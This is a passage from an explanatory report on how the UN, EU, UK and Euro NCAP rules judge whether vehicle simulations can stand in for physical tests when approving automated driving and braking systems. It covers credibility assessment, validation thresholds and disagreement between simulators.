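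Countries must write the global regulation into their own law before it affects manufacturers there. A country can decline to adopt it if it notifies the UN in writing and gives its reasons. In January, the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, asked in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) whether the draft was technically feasible and compatible with US standards. China's representative told the UN working party that China's national regulation builds on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

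The United Kingdom has kept *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (European Parliament and Council, 2018), an EU law on vehicle approval that covers simulation in general. It requires a manufacturer that replaces a test with a mathematical model to validate the model against a physical test.

In the European Union, the most detailed requirements for automated driving are in the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which applies to fully automated vehicles. Approval can't rest on simulation alone. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of track and road tests. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March but left the part on simulation unchanged. It added requirements for automated valet parking as a step towards lifting the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. UN Regulation 171,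 which the European Union has also published, covers driver-assistance systems. Its annex on simulation has almost the same title as the simulation part of the EU rules.

### How a credibility assessment works

The EU rules judge a simulation by its capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. To apply these criteria to the earlier braking example, suppose a manufacturer wants to use simulation to show that a car travelling at 15 m/s stops at least 1 metre from a pedestrian.

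1. **Intended use.** The manufacturer describes what the test should show, which assumptions the models make, and how accurate they have to be. It also considers how badly people could be hurt if the simulation were wrong and how much the results affect the driving system. This step follows ISO 26262, the standard on the safety of vehicle electronics, and some harmless tools need no full assessment.
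2. **Management.** The manufacturer stores every version of the tools that produced data for approval and records which version produced each result. It also shows that its staff are competent, for instance by applying the quality-management standard ISO 9001.
3. **Data.** It documents the measurements behind the models, such as recorded stops on the track, and how it adjusted the models to fit them.
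4. **Verification.** It checks that the program solves its equations correctly. This includes estimating errors from rounding and from the length of the time step, looking for inputs that produce unrealistic behaviour, and changing parameters to find out which ones matter most. Here, brake delay would be one of them.
5. **Validation.** It compares the simulation with the real world, using measures such as when braking starts, and shows that the match meets the thresholds it has set.
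6. **Uncertainty.** It estimates the errors in the inputs, the parameters and the structure of the models, and works out their combined effect on the result. If the effect is large, it adds a safety margin.

The manufacturer collects all this in a "simulation handbook". The authority examines the documents and may run its own physical tests. This process is meant to define the range of uses for which the simulation counts as evidence.

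The last step could prevent some misleading passes. In the earlier example, the car stopped 1.9 metres from the pedestrian with no brake delay and 0.4 metres away with a delay of 0.1 seconds. If the manufacturer knows only that the delay is between 0 and 0.1 seconds, the gap is uncertain by 1.5 metres. A simulation without the delay would then need to show a gap of at least 2.5 metres to pass, so the 1.9-metre result would not be enough.

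The manufacturer chooses the measures, validation scenarios and thresholds, and must justify them. The regulation sets no numerical limit on the difference between simulation and reality. It also expects the validation scenarios to be sufficient for the tools to perform the same way in other scenarios. The small-car experiments show that this is difficult, since one simulator was too lenient with blurred or foggy images and too strict with adversarial ones. The authority may not replace the manufacturer's judgment of staff competence with its own.

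### A rating scheme with numerical limits

Euro NCAP, which awards safety ratings to new cars, sets numerical limits in *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), its protocol for tests from January 2026. The protocol is not a law, and most of its limits are still provisional.

The manufacturer compares its simulation with its own physical tests. It then uses the simulation to predict how the car will perform over a grid of conditions, such as different speeds and points of impact. Euro NCAP picks cells of the grid at random, tests the real car in those conditions and compares the results with the predictions. At least 75% of these tests in each group of scenarios must match the simulation, or Euro NCAP rejects the simulation for that group. The manufacturer may then be able to simulate again.

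| Scenario group | Largest accepted difference between simulation and track |
|---|---|
| Vehicle or person ahead in the lane | 0.2 s in the TTC at which braking starts, 1 m in remaining distance, 1 m/s in impact speed |
| Vehicle or person crossing | 0.25 s in the TTC at which braking starts, 1 m/s in impact speed |
| Leaving the lane | 0.2 m in distance to the lane edge |

Random selection is a strength because the manufacturer can't adjust its simulation to suit the cells that Euro NCAP will check. But a small number of checks can't reliably detect a poor simulator. If only 60% of a simulator's results would match the track and Euro NCAP checked eight of them, there would be a 32% chance that at least 75% of the checked results would match.

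Simulated and real results can also match but lead to different verdicts. If the simulated car stops in time and the real one hits the pedestrian at 0.9 m/s, the difference in impact speed is still within the limit.

For conditions in an "extended range", the limits in the table don't apply. The only criterion is a score of at least 0.5 under the ISO specification TS 18571, which rates how well two curves match, in this case the simulated and real cars' acceleration. Before calculating the score, Euro NCAP shifts the simulated curve in time so that braking starts at the same moment in both. A simulated car that brakes half a second too early could therefore still match, although at 15 m/s it would have started braking 7.5 metres before the real one.

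Euro NCAP also lets manufacturers assume "perfect perception", meaning that every object that enters a sensor's idealised field of view appears in the simulation once the real sensors would have classified it. If the real sensors miss an object, any resulting failure can then show up only in the physical checks.

### Whether the rules ask about disagreement between simulators

Neither the EU rules on simulation nor the Euro NCAP protocol requires a manufacturer to run its tests in a second simulator.

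| Question | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Euro NCAP protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Is a second simulator required? | No, but comparing different modelling approaches is suggested where possible | No |
| Are repeated runs required? | Not explicitly, but the manufacturer must describe the variance of random models and be able to repeat their runs exactly | No |
| Must the manufacturer report disagreement? | With physical tests, as part of validation | With physical tests, through uploaded data |

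The EU requirement for exact repetition could rule out set-ups like the one in Osikowicz and colleagues' CARLA tests, in which no scenario repeated exactly. A manufacturer with a similar set-up would have to remove that variation or show that it could reproduce each run. The regulation doesn't set a minimum number of runs for measuring variance.

The suggestion to compare modelling approaches comes closest to addressing disagreement between simulators. It appears as one example of how a manufacturer might measure uncertainty in the structure of its models. If the braking test left a gap of 1.9 metres in one simulator and 0.4 metres in another, the manufacturer could report the 1.5-metre difference and add a margin for it. A manufacturer that used only the first simulator would have no difference to report, and the wording "whenever possible" makes the comparison easy to leave out.

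In May 2023, during UN talks on virtual tests of emergency braking, Germany's expert called for work on methodology, metrics and repeated runs, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Use of virtual testing in the assessment of AEBS*. The carmakers' representative supported simulation and wanted its validation to follow existing UN work.

The UN is now considering allowing virtual tests as an optional alternative to physical ones more widely in its vehicle regulations. The United Kingdom and the European Commission have made a proposal that builds on the new regulation on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a workshop on the proposal left several questions open, including how to define levels of credibility and how to deal with uncertainties and safety margins. Participants suggested holding another workshop in January.
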